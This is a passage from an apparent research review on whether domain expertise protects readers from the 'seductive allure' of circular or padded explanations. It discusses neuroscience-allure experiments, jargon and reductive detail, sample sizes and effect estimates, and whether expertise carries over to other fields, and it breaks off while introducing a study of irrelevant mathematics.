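# Does expert training protect readers from explanations that only seem good?

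## What makes a bad explanation satisfying, and what protection would mean

Explanatory allure is an explanation's power to satisfy readers through features that do not make it better. Psychologists study it mostly by asking people to rate short explanations of scientific findings, some sound and some empty. The research took its present form in 2008, when Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues reported that people without advanced training rated empty explanations of behaviour higher when they mentioned the brain.

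Whether training in a field removes that weakness matters wherever specialists have to judge arguments, including in the debate over risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Alignment arguments concern whether AI systems will pursue the goals their makers intend, and what follows if they do not. Machine learning researchers know the systems and philosophers know how to analyze arguments, but few people have training in both fields. Experiments have directly tested scientists and philosophers for susceptibility to explanatory allure and related errors, but the evidence for alignment arguments is mostly indirect.

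### Features that satisfy without explaining

Most of the empty explanations in this research are circular, meaning they restate the finding as its own explanation, as in "tea cools because its temperature falls." Hardly anyone accepts a case that plain, and *Circular but Suggestive* (Meyer and Keil, 2024) cites work in which even three-year-olds preferred a non-circular answer. But a little physics can hide the circularity, as in the paper's example that vocal cords change pitch by altering the frequency of vibrations in the air. Changing the frequency is just changing the pitch, described in physical terms, so the reader still doesn't learn that muscles in the throat stretch or shorten the cords. The detail about vibrations is reductive information, which is detail from a more basic science than the one the question belongs to.

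Brain areas in an explanation of behaviour are the best-studied kind of reductive information, but other kinds can also make explanations more satisfying. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor ordered six sciences from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry down to physics, and wrote explanations that included irrelevant detail from the next science down. One item asked why male anole lizards bob their heads faster when other males are near. The empty answer was little more than a statement that such bobbing is common in the mating season, and the added sentence linked aggression to testosterone. Across the six sciences, 259 people rated the versions with added detail 1.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and equally long versions without it 1.04. The difference was small. Among the individual sciences,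 it was statistically significant only in psychology, and in social science the versions without the detail scored higher.

The contrast was sharper within psychology. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that sentences about the brain raised students' ratings by about a third of a point more than sentences from genetics, physics or computing did, although the students admired the natural sciences nearly as much as neuroscience. These results fit together if readers are drawn to the science one level below the one being explained, and not to hard science in general. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, saw much the same pattern when they asked 82 people which methods would help to answer various scientific questions.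 Participants mostly chose methods from the question's own field or the one just below it.

Processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text, is a different source of satisfaction. Readers can mistake it for truth or understanding. Assembly instructions in large clear type may seem more trustworthy than the same instructions in cramped grey print. According to Schwarz (2020), people use such feelings of ease as information, alongside a message's content, when they judge its truth or decide whom to trust.

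The evidence is mostly against the idea that brain talk works through fluency, with vivid pictures and confident prose making an explanation easy to take in. When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added brain images to written neuroscience, ratings rose by a negligible 0.05 of a point. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo asked why some candy gives off light when crushed, and offered the circular answer that visible light can result because the candy is crushed. Replacing the plain words with talk of colliding "charged leptons" made such circular answers 0.40 of a point more satisfying but 0.48 of a point less comprehensible. Jargon brought no such gain in satisfaction to explanations that were already complete. Cruz and Lombrozo infer that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation, then assume that the unfamiliar term fills it.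 Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so readers cannot have been learning something from the words.

Readers can also believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they actually can, and notice the mistake only when they try. This is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give the example of a person who is asked how a toilet works and is surprised to find it hard to explain. Researchers measure the illusion by having people rate their understanding, write out an explanation and rate themselves again. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

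One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with understanding how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Teaching can cause a similar confusion. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, viewers of a physics video may mistake understanding what happens for understanding the underlying mechanism.

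### One finding in four versions

The best-known test item in this literature concerns the "curse of knowledge". Researchers drew up a list of facts that about half of people know. Participants said which facts they knew and then estimated how many other people would know each one. Those who knew a fact guessed too high. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it, when the true figure is 50%. Readers of the item then see one of four explanations, condensed here.

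| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **No brain sentence** | People struggle to take the viewpoint of someone who may lack the fact, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| **Brain sentence added** | Scans point to frontal-lobe circuitry that plays a part in self-knowledge. People struggle to take the viewpoint of someone who may lack the fact, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | Scans point to frontal-lobe circuitry that plays a part in self-knowledge. People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

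The good explanation gives a cause that accounts for the direction of the error. Someone who cannot set her own knowledge aside assumes that others share it, so when she knows a fact, she overestimates how likely they are to know it. The circular explanation only repeats that people are bad at judging others.

The frontal-lobe sentence helps neither of them. The task makes participants consult their own knowledge, so one would expect circuitry for self-knowledge to be active whatever they answer. If people who knew about Hartford had guessed too low instead, the sentence would have fitted just as well, but the projection account would have failed. Brain evidence could in principle bear on the cause of the curse, for example if patients with damage to that circuitry turned out to be free of it, but the item contains no such evidence. Weisberg and colleagues say that the material added to these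 items mainly translates part of the description into neuroscientific terms, and expert neuroscientists agreed that it did not explain why the findings occur.

Small changes in wording affect what the item measures. In the 2008 version, the frontal-lobe phrase came directly after "because", which moved the circular restatement into a separate sentence. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues point out that readers could miss the circularity because of the grammar alone. They moved the brain sentence to the end and removed its causal claim, and it still raised ratings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) kept the brain information at the front but in its own sentence, so the rest of the explanation stayed nearly constant. That sentence still says the curse of knowledge happens "because of" the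 circuitry, so an expert who rates this version lower may be objecting to an unsupported causal claim rather than to an irrelevant remark.

Meyer and Keil doubt that the extra satisfaction is a mistake. A reader who learns that vocal cords alter vibrations in the air knows to look for something in the throat that could speed a vibration up or slow it down. They had 260 people rate the insight they got from single sentences on a 100-point scale. Circular sentences with reductive information scored about 12 points higher than circular sentences without it, and true mechanisms scored about 20 points higher. In a second study with 89 people, those who found a reductive sentence insightful also tended to say that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms, with a correlation of about 0.5. This is suggestive, but the same people gave both ratings one after the other, and the study did not test whether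 the sentences led anyone to a better explanation. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues also asked participants to judge the explanation's quality, and described better explanations as more logically sound. By that standard, a hint about where an explanation may lie should add little to the rating.

The second study also bears on whether knowledge helps. If readers overrate jargon because they assume it fills a gap, as Cruz and Lombrozo propose, then a reader who knows what the terms mean should see that the gap is still there. Yet Meyer and Keil's participants found the reductive sentences about equally insightful whether or not they had already worked out the lower-level fact. Only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people who said they had, and these were members of the public reporting on their own prior knowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect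 of real expertise, but it does make it unsafe to assume there is one.

### Three kinds of protection

Saying that training "protects" experts could mean any of three things. Training might reduce the allure effect, which is the rise in a reader's rating of an explanation when logically irrelevant information is added to it. It might increase discrimination, which is how much higher readers rate good explanations than bad ones on average. Or it might help readers judge more accurately how well they understand the subject.

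The four versions of the test item yield the first two quantities by simple arithmetic. Write G and C for the ratings of the good and the circular explanation without the brain sentence, and G⁺ and C⁺ for the ratings with it. Then:

- Allure effect = (G⁺ + C⁺)/2 − (G + C)/2
- Discrimination = (G + G⁺)/2 − (C + C⁺)/2

The ratings below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reader | G | G⁺ | C | C⁺ | Allure effect | Discrimination |
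|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Logician | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Brain sceptic | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Uneven expert | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The logician is far better than the novice at telling an explanation from a restatement, but still adds a point to the rating of any explanation that mentions the frontal lobes. The brain sceptic no longer adds that point, but is no better than the novice at spotting a circular explanation. The uneven expert responds to the same mention by taking a point off the good explanation and adding a point to the circular one. These responses average to an allure effect of zero, which can be mistaken for immunity, so anyone reading these experiments needs the separate ratings as well as the average.

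Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found something like the logician's pattern in real data. Students who did better on tests of analytical thinking were somewhat better at telling good explanations from bad ones, but hardly any less swayed by neuroscience. Some tests used puzzles, such as asking what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind, but the answer is five. Other tests asked whether conclusions followed from premises. In the last three of the four experiments, six of nine correlations between test scores and the ability to tell good explanations from bad were statistically significant, though modest, at about 0.2 to 0.3. Of eighteen correlations between test scores and the extra appeal of neuroscience, one was significant, at −0.24. The first experiment found no link of either sort.

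To measure how well a reader knows the limits of her own understanding, someone has to ask her to produce an explanation, because none of those ratings measures it. A reader with an allure effect of zero and a discrimination of 4 might rate her own ability to explain the curse of knowledge at 6 out of 7, then write an explanation that independent judges rate at 3. Cruz and Lombrozo compared lay readers' predictions with others' judgments in this way. People who had read an explanation containing jargon, and then failed to reproduce the jargon in their own, were especially bad at predicting how others would judge what they wrote.

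### Separating training from everything that comes with it

Domain training is formal study or research experience in a particular field. People who have it also tend to have more general education, higher intelligence, and a more reflective thinking style, meaning they check a first intuition before accepting it. A neuroscience professor probably has more of all four than the average survey participant, and any of them might account for a difference in ratings.

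Some studies use a measure of expertise that mixes training in the subject with general education. Väth and colleagues placed 430 people on a six-step scale of "expertise": no high school diploma, a diploma, a general degree, a degree in natural science, a doctorate, and a research or teaching post, the last two in neuroscience or a related field. Only the top two steps, with 84 people on them, represent training in the subject that the irrelevant sentences came from. The statistical model treated the scale as a single number, so a trend along it cannot separate the effect of neuroscience training from that of more schooling of any kind.

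A cleaner scale would not solve the problem of selection, because people are not randomly assigned to become neuroscientists. Shiffrin and colleagues retell an 1886 warning from Simon Newcomb, who noted that places where people took more quinine also had more fever. People took quinine because fever was common there; the quinine did not cause it. Similarly, people who already dislike loose explanations may enter a demanding science, while those who tolerate them may leave before the doctorate. Experts would then outperform novices even if their training had taught them nothing about explanations.

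Over their careers, experts also come to differ from novices in ways other than skill at judging explanations. Some will know the curse of knowledge from a textbook and recognise the standard account, which takes memory more than judgement. Some will have become stricter about everything they read. Strictness alone lowers all four ratings together without changing the allure effect or discrimination, which is one good reason to analyse differences between ratings instead of the ratings themselves.

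Researchers can narrow the gap by adjusting statistically for schooling and test scores, but only for traits they thought to measure. They can also test the same students before and after a course, which removes stable differences between people. This requires a similar group that takes both tests without the course, because anyone may improve on a second attempt. However, a course is a poor substitute for ten years of research. The other option is to give each expert both in-field explanations, from the subject of her training, and out-of-field ones. Her intelligence, schooling and general habits of thought are the same for both, so they are unlikely to explain an advantage that appears only in her own field. But people tend to choose fields that suited them from the start, so training may not account for all of that advantage.

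## How well experts detect irrelevant detail in their own field

The idea that neuroscientists can see through irrelevant neuroscience goes back to Weisberg and colleagues' 2008 paper. They gave 18 test items, including the curse of knowledge, to 81 novices and to 48 experts in cognitive neuroscience. Everyone rated both good and circular explanations, from −3 to +3, for how satisfying they were. Some people in each group saw only versions with a brain sentence, and the rest saw only versions without one. (A third group, students in a neuroscience class, responded much as the novices did.)

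| Average rating | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation, no brain sentence | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Good explanation with brain sentence | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Circular explanation, no brain sentence | −0.73 | −1.07 |
| Circular explanation with brain sentence | 0.16 | −0.87 |
| Discrimination, no brain sentence | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Discrimination with brain sentence | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The brain sentence barely changed novices' ratings of good explanations, but it raised their ratings of circular ones by 0.89 of a point, enough to move them from unsatisfying to satisfying. Experts' ratings of circular explanations rose by only 0.20, which was not statistically significant, and their ratings of good explanations fell by 0.63. The allure effect, the average change across good and circular explanations, was 0.47 for novices and −0.22 for experts.

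The experts look better than immune on that average, but the brain sentence cut discrimination between sound and empty explanations by more than half in both groups, by 0.85 among novices and 0.83 among experts. Novices lost discrimination by becoming too generous to empty explanations, and experts by becoming harsher on sound ones.

The experts were also no better than novices at telling a cause from a restatement when the explanation didn't mention the brain. Their discrimination score was 1.48, compared with 1.59 for novices. They were stricter, with ratings about three-quarters of a point lower across the four versions. Their reaction to the brain sentence is what set them apart in this experiment, and even that reaction needs some defending.

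### Marking down a good explanation

Suppose an expert reads that people overestimate what others know because they project their own knowledge onto them, and she finds this explanation mildly satisfying. A second expert reads the same explanation, preceded by a sentence about frontal-lobe circuitry, and finds it mildly unsatisfying. Has the second expert made a mistake?

The second expert's reaction is arguably a mistake, because the explanation still gives the cause. Adding a useless sentence to the projection account doesn't change how well it explains why people guess too high. A journal referee who reacted the same way might reject a sound paper because of an irrelevant paragraph on brain scans.

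The word "because" in the 2008 wording turned the remark about circuitry into a causal claim that brain scans can't support, so an expert may reasonably prefer an explanation without that claim.

If that was the experts' reason, though, one might expect them to mark down the circular explanations too, since those contained the same unsupported claim, but they didn't. That could still have been their reason if they judged each explanation by its worst part. A circular explanation is already bad by that standard, so another fault would barely lower its rating, but the same fault could lower the rating of a good explanation. If a fault should instead lower every explanation's rating by the same amount, the experts were too hard on the good explanations or too easy on the circular ones. We can't tell from the ratings which standard they had in mind.

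Some penalty seems fair on either standard, but its size is harder to defend. Without the brain sentence, experts rated explanations that gave a cause 1.48 points higher than those that gave none. Adding the sentence lowered their ratings of good explanations by 0.63 points, more than two-fifths of that gap, although a reader could fix the fault by crossing the sentence out.

Researchers could settle this by giving experts the version that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues wrote for students, in which the brain sentence comes last and makes no causal claim. If experts stopped marking down good explanations, they had been objecting to a bad inference. If they still marked them down, they were probably reacting to the irrelevant neuroscience itself, or to padding of any kind.

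There is also some evidence that the penalty does not require expertise in neuroscience. From 2008 to 2022, a researcher on the replication by Väth and colleagues ran a classroom version of the experiment with 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates in Göttingen. Each student rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to +2. The brain sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed that of the circular one, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. The gap between the two explanations fell from 0.87 to 0.21.

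Second- and third-year students showed the same pattern as the experts. The result comes from a single item, which the students rated during a course on good scientific practice that may have made them more skeptical. Results also varied considerably from year to year, and the preference for the good explanation that didn't mention the brain became clear only after about 400 ratings. Still, marking down a good explanation for mentioning the brain doesn't show that a reader knows much about the brain.

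### What 48 experts can show

Experts' lack of response counts as protection only if laypeople would have responded to the same material. Most evidence suggests they would, though less strongly than the 2008 novices did. In a meta-analysis cited by Väth and colleagues, Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments on laypeople and found that added neuroscience had an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which is small relative to the spread of ratings. The effect was 0.28 when people rated satisfaction, quality or their own understanding, but only 0.09 when they said whether they were convinced or agreed.

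Even the average effect of 0.25 may be too high, because there were fewer small experiments with null results than expected, a common sign that researchers left such results unpublished. Another possible explanation in the meta-analysis is that many of the small experiments measured satisfaction, where the effect does seem to be larger. Dropping eight outlying experiments lowered the average to 0.20.

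Attempts to reproduce the wider effect of reductive information have been less successful. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) report three preregistered online experiments that used materials similar or identical to the originals and found no effect. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, and may be changing over time. Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) add that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether participants were liberal or conservative. Their conference abstract, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, appears to describe the same three experiments.

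FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failure, a 2023 attempt by Boyce and colleagues to repeat the six-science experiment. Reductive information had no significant effect, but neither did the difference between good and bad explanations, which had an especially strong effect in the original. This failure is less informative because an experiment that doesn't clearly detect the difference between a cause and a restatement is poorly suited to detecting a subtler effect.

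These results make it risky to test experts alone and compare them with laypeople from an earlier experiment. Weisberg and colleagues avoided that problem by testing their own novices, but the small number of experts in their study is a weakness.

There were 28 experts in one condition and 20 in the other. By our calculation, not Weisberg and colleagues', the experiment would have had about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if neuroscientists were exactly as susceptible as the average layperson in the meta-analysis, with a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 250 experts in each condition. The absence of a significant allure effect among the experts is therefore almost no evidence by itself that they are immune.

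The experts' estimated allure effect of −0.22 is more useful than the significance test because it is negative. How far above this the true effect might lie depends on how much individual experts' average ratings differed. If their standard deviation was 0.8 of a point, which is plausible for averages over many items on a seven-point scale, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.69 to 0.26 and excludes the novices' 0.47. The interval would reach 0.47 only if the standard deviation were about 1.15 or more.

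The novices' figure is also an estimate. If the novices were split evenly between conditions and varied as much as the experts, the difference between the two groups' allure effects was 0.68, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.3. So the experts were probably less susceptible than these novices, but how much less is very uncertain. The experts' own interval still includes an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.20 of a point here.

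The evidence is even weaker for circular explanations, where protection matters most. Adding irrelevant detail raised the experts' ratings of these by 0.20. If the standard deviation for circular explanations was one point, the interval around that estimate runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. This narrowly excludes the novices' rise of 0.89, but the detail could still have raised experts' ratings substantially. The experts' average change was negative only because they rated good explanations lower when irrelevant detail was added.

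The science blogger Neuroskeptic points out in *Critiquing a Classic* that the novices and experts were not matched. A larger sample would not have fixed this. The novices averaged 20 years old and the experts 27, and the paper did not make clear who the novices were or how the researchers had found them. The groups may also have differed in education, intelligence or beliefs. An average age of 27 also suggests that many of the experts were early in their careers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how decades of research affect a reader.

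Neuroskeptic also noted that the versions with neuroscience were longer and offered two apparent explanations instead of one, and proposed a third condition with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, later addressed length in a study of 322 people. They found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying. That answers the objection for general readers but not for experts, who may mark down a good explanation because it has grown longer without getting better, so the extra-psychology condition would be worth running on them.

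### A larger sample, with a sliding scale of expertise

Väth and colleagues covered a wider range of people by using a six-step scale of expertise. The 430 participants in their online study each rated up to four explanations, each in a different version and about a different finding. The results supported the researchers' prediction that people with more expertise would respond less to irrelevant neuroscience, but not their prediction that these people would also be better at telling good explanations from circular ones.

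They analysed the ratings with an ordinal model, which estimates how a feature of the explanation changes the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. The effect of the brain sentence, in logarithms of those odds, was

0.326 − 0.446 × *z*

where *z* is the reader's level of expertise, counted in standard deviations above or below the sample's average level. Setting this to zero gives *z* = 0.73. The average level was 2.223 and the standard deviation 1.454, so the effect disappears at 2.223 + 0.73 × 1.454, or about level 3.3. (A note under the table of coefficients names the presence of neuroscience as the baseline, which would reverse the result. The paper's text and its plot of the ratings both show less expert readers favouring the brain sentence, so the note is probably a slip.)

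The same formula gives an estimate for each level. In the last column, a figure above 1 means that the brain sentence made higher ratings more likely, and a figure below 1 means that it made them less likely.

| Level | Expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| 1 | High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| 2 | General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
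| 3 | Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| 4 | Doctorate in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Research or teaching post in those fields | 51 | 0.6 |

For comparison, replacing a circular explanation with a good one multiplied the odds by 2.0. By this estimate, readers with only a high school diploma gave as much credit for a remark about the brain as for an actual cause.

The estimated point where the effect disappears is between a natural science degree and a neuroscience doctorate, about where one would hope, but it is imprecise. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the point could lie anywhere from about 2.7 to 4.4 on the scale. The model also uses the same change in the effect for every step up the scale, so it would show a smooth decline even if all the change had happened at one step.

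That assumption matters because only the top two levels measure neuroscience training, yet in the table most of the pull has disappeared by level 3. Either schooling and general scientific education account for much of the drop, or fitting a straight line has spread the effect of neuroscience training across all six levels. Earlier research covered by the meta-analysis found no link between overall education and susceptibility, which favours the second explanation. Comparing the 84 people at the top with the 73 science graduates just below them would be more informative than the slope.

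At level 5 the brain sentence lowered ratings, as it had among the 2008 experts. The 2008 experts marked down good explanations but barely changed their ratings of circular ones, whereas Väth and colleagues report that their experts rated circular explanations lower when they included neuroscience. They also found no reliable sign that the brain sentence's effect depended on whether the explanation was good. This looks more like a uniform penalty for irrelevant or unsupported material, which preserves the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations. That is more reassuring about expert judgement than the 2008 result, although the change in wording between the studies may explain the difference.

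The second prediction was that experts would be better at telling good explanations from bad. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a seven-point scale, and this gap of 0.69 did not grow reliably with expertise. Some experts with years of academic work gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3, near or at the top of the scale, even though these explanations only repeated the finding and the experts should have had no trouble with the vocabulary.

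The evidence is too weak to conclude that experts are no better than laypeople at this. Each participant rated at most two good and two circular explanations, each of a different finding. Average ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and circular explanations, so a circular explanation of an agreeable finding could easily be rated above a good explanation of an awkward one. The researchers had also hoped for 1,000 participants but stopped at 584, of whom 430 gave usable ratings. With 84 people on the top two levels, the study could have missed a moderate advantage. A wide gap is possible, since experts in a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues rated good explanations 2.19 points higher than bad ones.

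Problems with the items may partly explain the result. Väth and colleagues recommend checking the items in more depth before anyone uses them again. Some restatements may sound informative to a specialist, who fills in the missing mechanism from memory and then thinks the text supplied it. This mistake would be different from being impressed by a brain scan, and knowing more neuroscience would make it more likely.

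### How much training it takes

A little training does not seem to be enough to protect readers. *The seductive allure effect extends from neuroscientific to psychoanalytic explanations* (2022) describes a test of 109 Turkish medical students with a basic knowledge of psychiatry and clinical neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings of both good and circular explanations, and raised the circular ones more. Psychoanalysis, which still has an important place in psychiatric training in Turkey, raised ratings of circular explanations by a similar amount but did not raise ratings of good ones.

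The psychoanalytic result is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity protects readers. These students had met both vocabularies in their training, yet both still made an empty explanation look better to them. Students in a basic course may learn that a field matters to a question before they learn what the field can and cannot explain. But there was no untrained group for comparison, so these students may still have been less susceptible than other people their age.

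In *The public find articles about education more convincing*, Jarrett (2018) describes research that suggests the same. Extraneous neuroscience made articles about education more convincing, especially to readers who knew more neuroscience, though even they knew only a modest amount. If that holds up, susceptibility may rise with a little knowledge and fall only later. Väth and colleagues could not have detected this pattern, because their model fits a straight line and their scale had no level for people with a course or two in neuroscience.

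### Knowing the subject or knowing the science behind the detail

The neuroscientists in these experiments knew about the brain, the subject of the irrelevant sentence, and as cognitive neuroscientists they also knew a good deal about the behaviour being explained. Either kind of knowledge could have protected them. Someone who understands frontal-lobe circuitry can see that the sentence proves nothing, and understanding the curse of knowledge is enough to see that the explanation doesn't need it.

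Diekmann and colleagues (2015) came closer to separating the two. They asked experts in personnel selection to evaluate a personality test presented with neuroscience information, and the neuroscience did not sway them. The experts had no particular training in neuroscience, so knowing their own subject may be enough. But they were judging a product, not an explanation. The meta-analysis also found that neuroscience does very little to convince even laypeople, as opposed to satisfying them, so the experts may have had little to resist.

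Experts also seem to be more careful with sweeping generalisations in scientific writing. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, studied sentences such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which leave unclear whether the claim holds for some people, most people or everyone. Scientists often write this way even when their samples are too small or unrepresentative to support the generalisation. The researchers wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine as a bare generalisation, in the past tense, and with hedges such as "might" or "suggests". They then asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine, how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

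Laypeople judged the bare generalisations to be more widely applicable and more credible than most of the scientists did. One possible explanation is that people who know how researchers obtain such results mentally add the missing "some". A simpler one is that scientists rate everything lower, as the 2008 experts did. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing how much each group's ratings drop when the same conclusion is worded more cautiously. Education also complicates the comparison, because all of the experts and none of the laypeople had more than an undergraduate degree.

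Peters and colleagues expected scientists to read these sentences more narrowly because scientists have a general habit of checking a claim's source, content and context, and because they share background knowledge with the people who write the papers. The habit could help a psychologist reading a paper on vaccines or physics, but the shared knowledge would help her mainly with psychology.

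## Whether protection extends beyond the trained field

A microbiologist who recognizes an empty explanation in microbiology may still be fooled by one in linguistics, depending on what her training has given her. The best clue to what it has given her comes from lay readers. Cruz and Lombrozo proposed that lay readers trust an unfamiliar term to fill the gap in a circular explanation. If so, an expert's advantage is that she can check whether the term does fill it.

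One of their questions was why food waste in landfills adds to greenhouse gas emissions. The circular answer was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases. The jargon version named two of these, hydrolysis and acidogenesis. A complete answer would add that the waste breaks down into simpler molecules, that microorganisms turn these into acids, and that bacteria living without oxygen turn the acids into methane. A lay reader might assume that the two terms cover all of this, but a microbiologist knows that hydrolysis splits molecules and acidogenesis makes acids, so she can see that the answer stops before any greenhouse gas is produced.

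To test the idea, the researchers asked 1,014 people how many gaps they saw in each explanation and how satisfying it was. Jargon made circular explanations 0.80 points more satisfying on a seven-point scale, and readers saw fewer gaps in them. The change in perceived gaps statistically accounted for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction, and about three-quarters when the technical terms were invented. But people gave both ratings on the same page, so those who liked an explanation may have rated it favorably on both. Trust in the writer is a less likely cause, because jargon made the writer seem more expert even when the explanation was complete, yet it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying.

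Two further experiments are more convincing because they made readers look for the gap. In one, people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question that only the complete version would have helped them answer, and then rated the explanation again. For circular explanations, the advantage from jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In the other, people tried to write their own explanation, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

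These results point to two kinds of protection, and only one of them is local. Knowing what the terms mean helps only where those terms occur. Suppose a linguist tells the microbiologist that the *t* in Latin *vita* softened into the *d* of Spanish *vida* through lenition. She may not realise that lenition is just the linguist's word for the softening of consonants. She might even be more trusting than a layperson, because in her own field a technical term usually does stand for something that somebody has worked out. (That is a guess. Cruz and Lombrozo tested only laypeople, though they expect that better-informed or more sceptical readers might question whether the jargon belongs there.)

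By contrast, readers can use the habit of asking how a cause leads to its effect in any field. When a researcher prompted them to do this, Cruz and Lombrozo's participants lost nearly half of their excess satisfaction without learning any microbiology, but about half of the effect remained. A scientist reading outside her field has to prompt herself, and when the answer is a word she doesn't know, she may not be able to tell whether the answer is good.

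So expert training should protect readers strongly in their own field and less in others, though readers who routinely test explanations should keep some protection in those other fields.

### Scientists and philosophers as outsiders

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, came closest to directly testing whether protection extends beyond the trained field. They asked 580 people with graduate-level training in one of six sciences or in philosophy to judge scientific explanations. The scientists were still influenced by irrelevant detail from a more basic science when the explanation came from outside their own field. Other psychologists cite the study as evidence that expertise protects people within their own field.

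A chemist has had the same schooling whether she is reading about chemistry or psychology, so general education can't easily explain why she would do better with chemistry. The out-of-field result also shows that the detail in the explanations could sway these readers. Their resistance in their own field is therefore stronger evidence that training protects them than it would have been in experiments like those of Lonergan and colleagues, where such detail had no measurable effect.

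It is harder to say how much protection experts lose outside their own field. Väth and colleagues report that, on a scale from −3 to +3, the experts as a whole gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. The experts disagreed a lot, with standard deviations of 1.56 and 1.97 respectively. If ratings of the bad explanations were roughly bell-shaped, more than a quarter of them were above zero. Some of those positive ratings may have come from experts outside their field and others from specialists who found a restatement agreeable, but the pooled averages don't show how many came from each group.

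They also cannot show how the philosophers did, and philosophers are the most interesting group in the design. Philosophers are outsiders to all six sciences, but they have spent years looking for circular arguments. If that skill protects them, it should do so across all six. If protection depends on knowing what the technical terms mean, philosophers should respond to irrelevant detail much as a chemist does when reading psychology.

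Philosophers might distinguish good explanations from bad ones well but still show an ordinary allure effect, because a philosopher who doesn't know a technical term is no better placed than a layperson to check whether it fills a gap. The more analytical undergraduates tested by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues showed a similar pattern, but undergraduates who score well on a logic test are a poor stand-in for people with graduate training in philosophy.

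Scientific training may also help people judge explanations outside the field they trained in. Väth and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, members of the public judged explanations from six sciences, and those who knew more science or had taken science courses were better at telling good explanations from bad. The advantage therefore wasn't confined to one specialism. The courses may have taught them this skill, or may have attracted people who already had it.

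The boundary of a field also complicates the question. *Is Empiricism Innate?* reports a survey of 400 academics about the origins of basic perceptual and cognitive abilities. Half of them worked in the "mind sciences", such as psychology, neuroscience and linguistics. The academics thought that these abilities first appear at ages more than four times those suggested by published findings, and 64% of their explanations appealed to learning. Mind scientists gave fewer learning-based explanations than natural scientists and humanities scholars did, but they still preferred such explanations.

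This was a mistaken preference about a matter of fact, not a response to irrelevant detail, but it shows that the label "mind scientist" may not guarantee expertise on a particular question. A linguist or a neuroscientist who works on adults counts as a mind scientist but may never have read a paper on infants, which would make her nearly an outsider on this question. Academics as a whole favored learning as an explanation less than the general public did. But half of them were mind scientists, who may account for much of the difference, so it may not reflect a benefit of education in general.

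In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne calls experts who pass judgement where they lack competence "epistemic trespassers", and argues that we should doubt their reliability. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, one of them for chemistry, and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Famous cases like this show that a person can excel in one science and be seriously wrong in another, but not how often trespassers go wrong, since nobody collects the cases in which a chemist was right about medicine.

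### Irrelevant mathematics

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues admired equations too much. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100.

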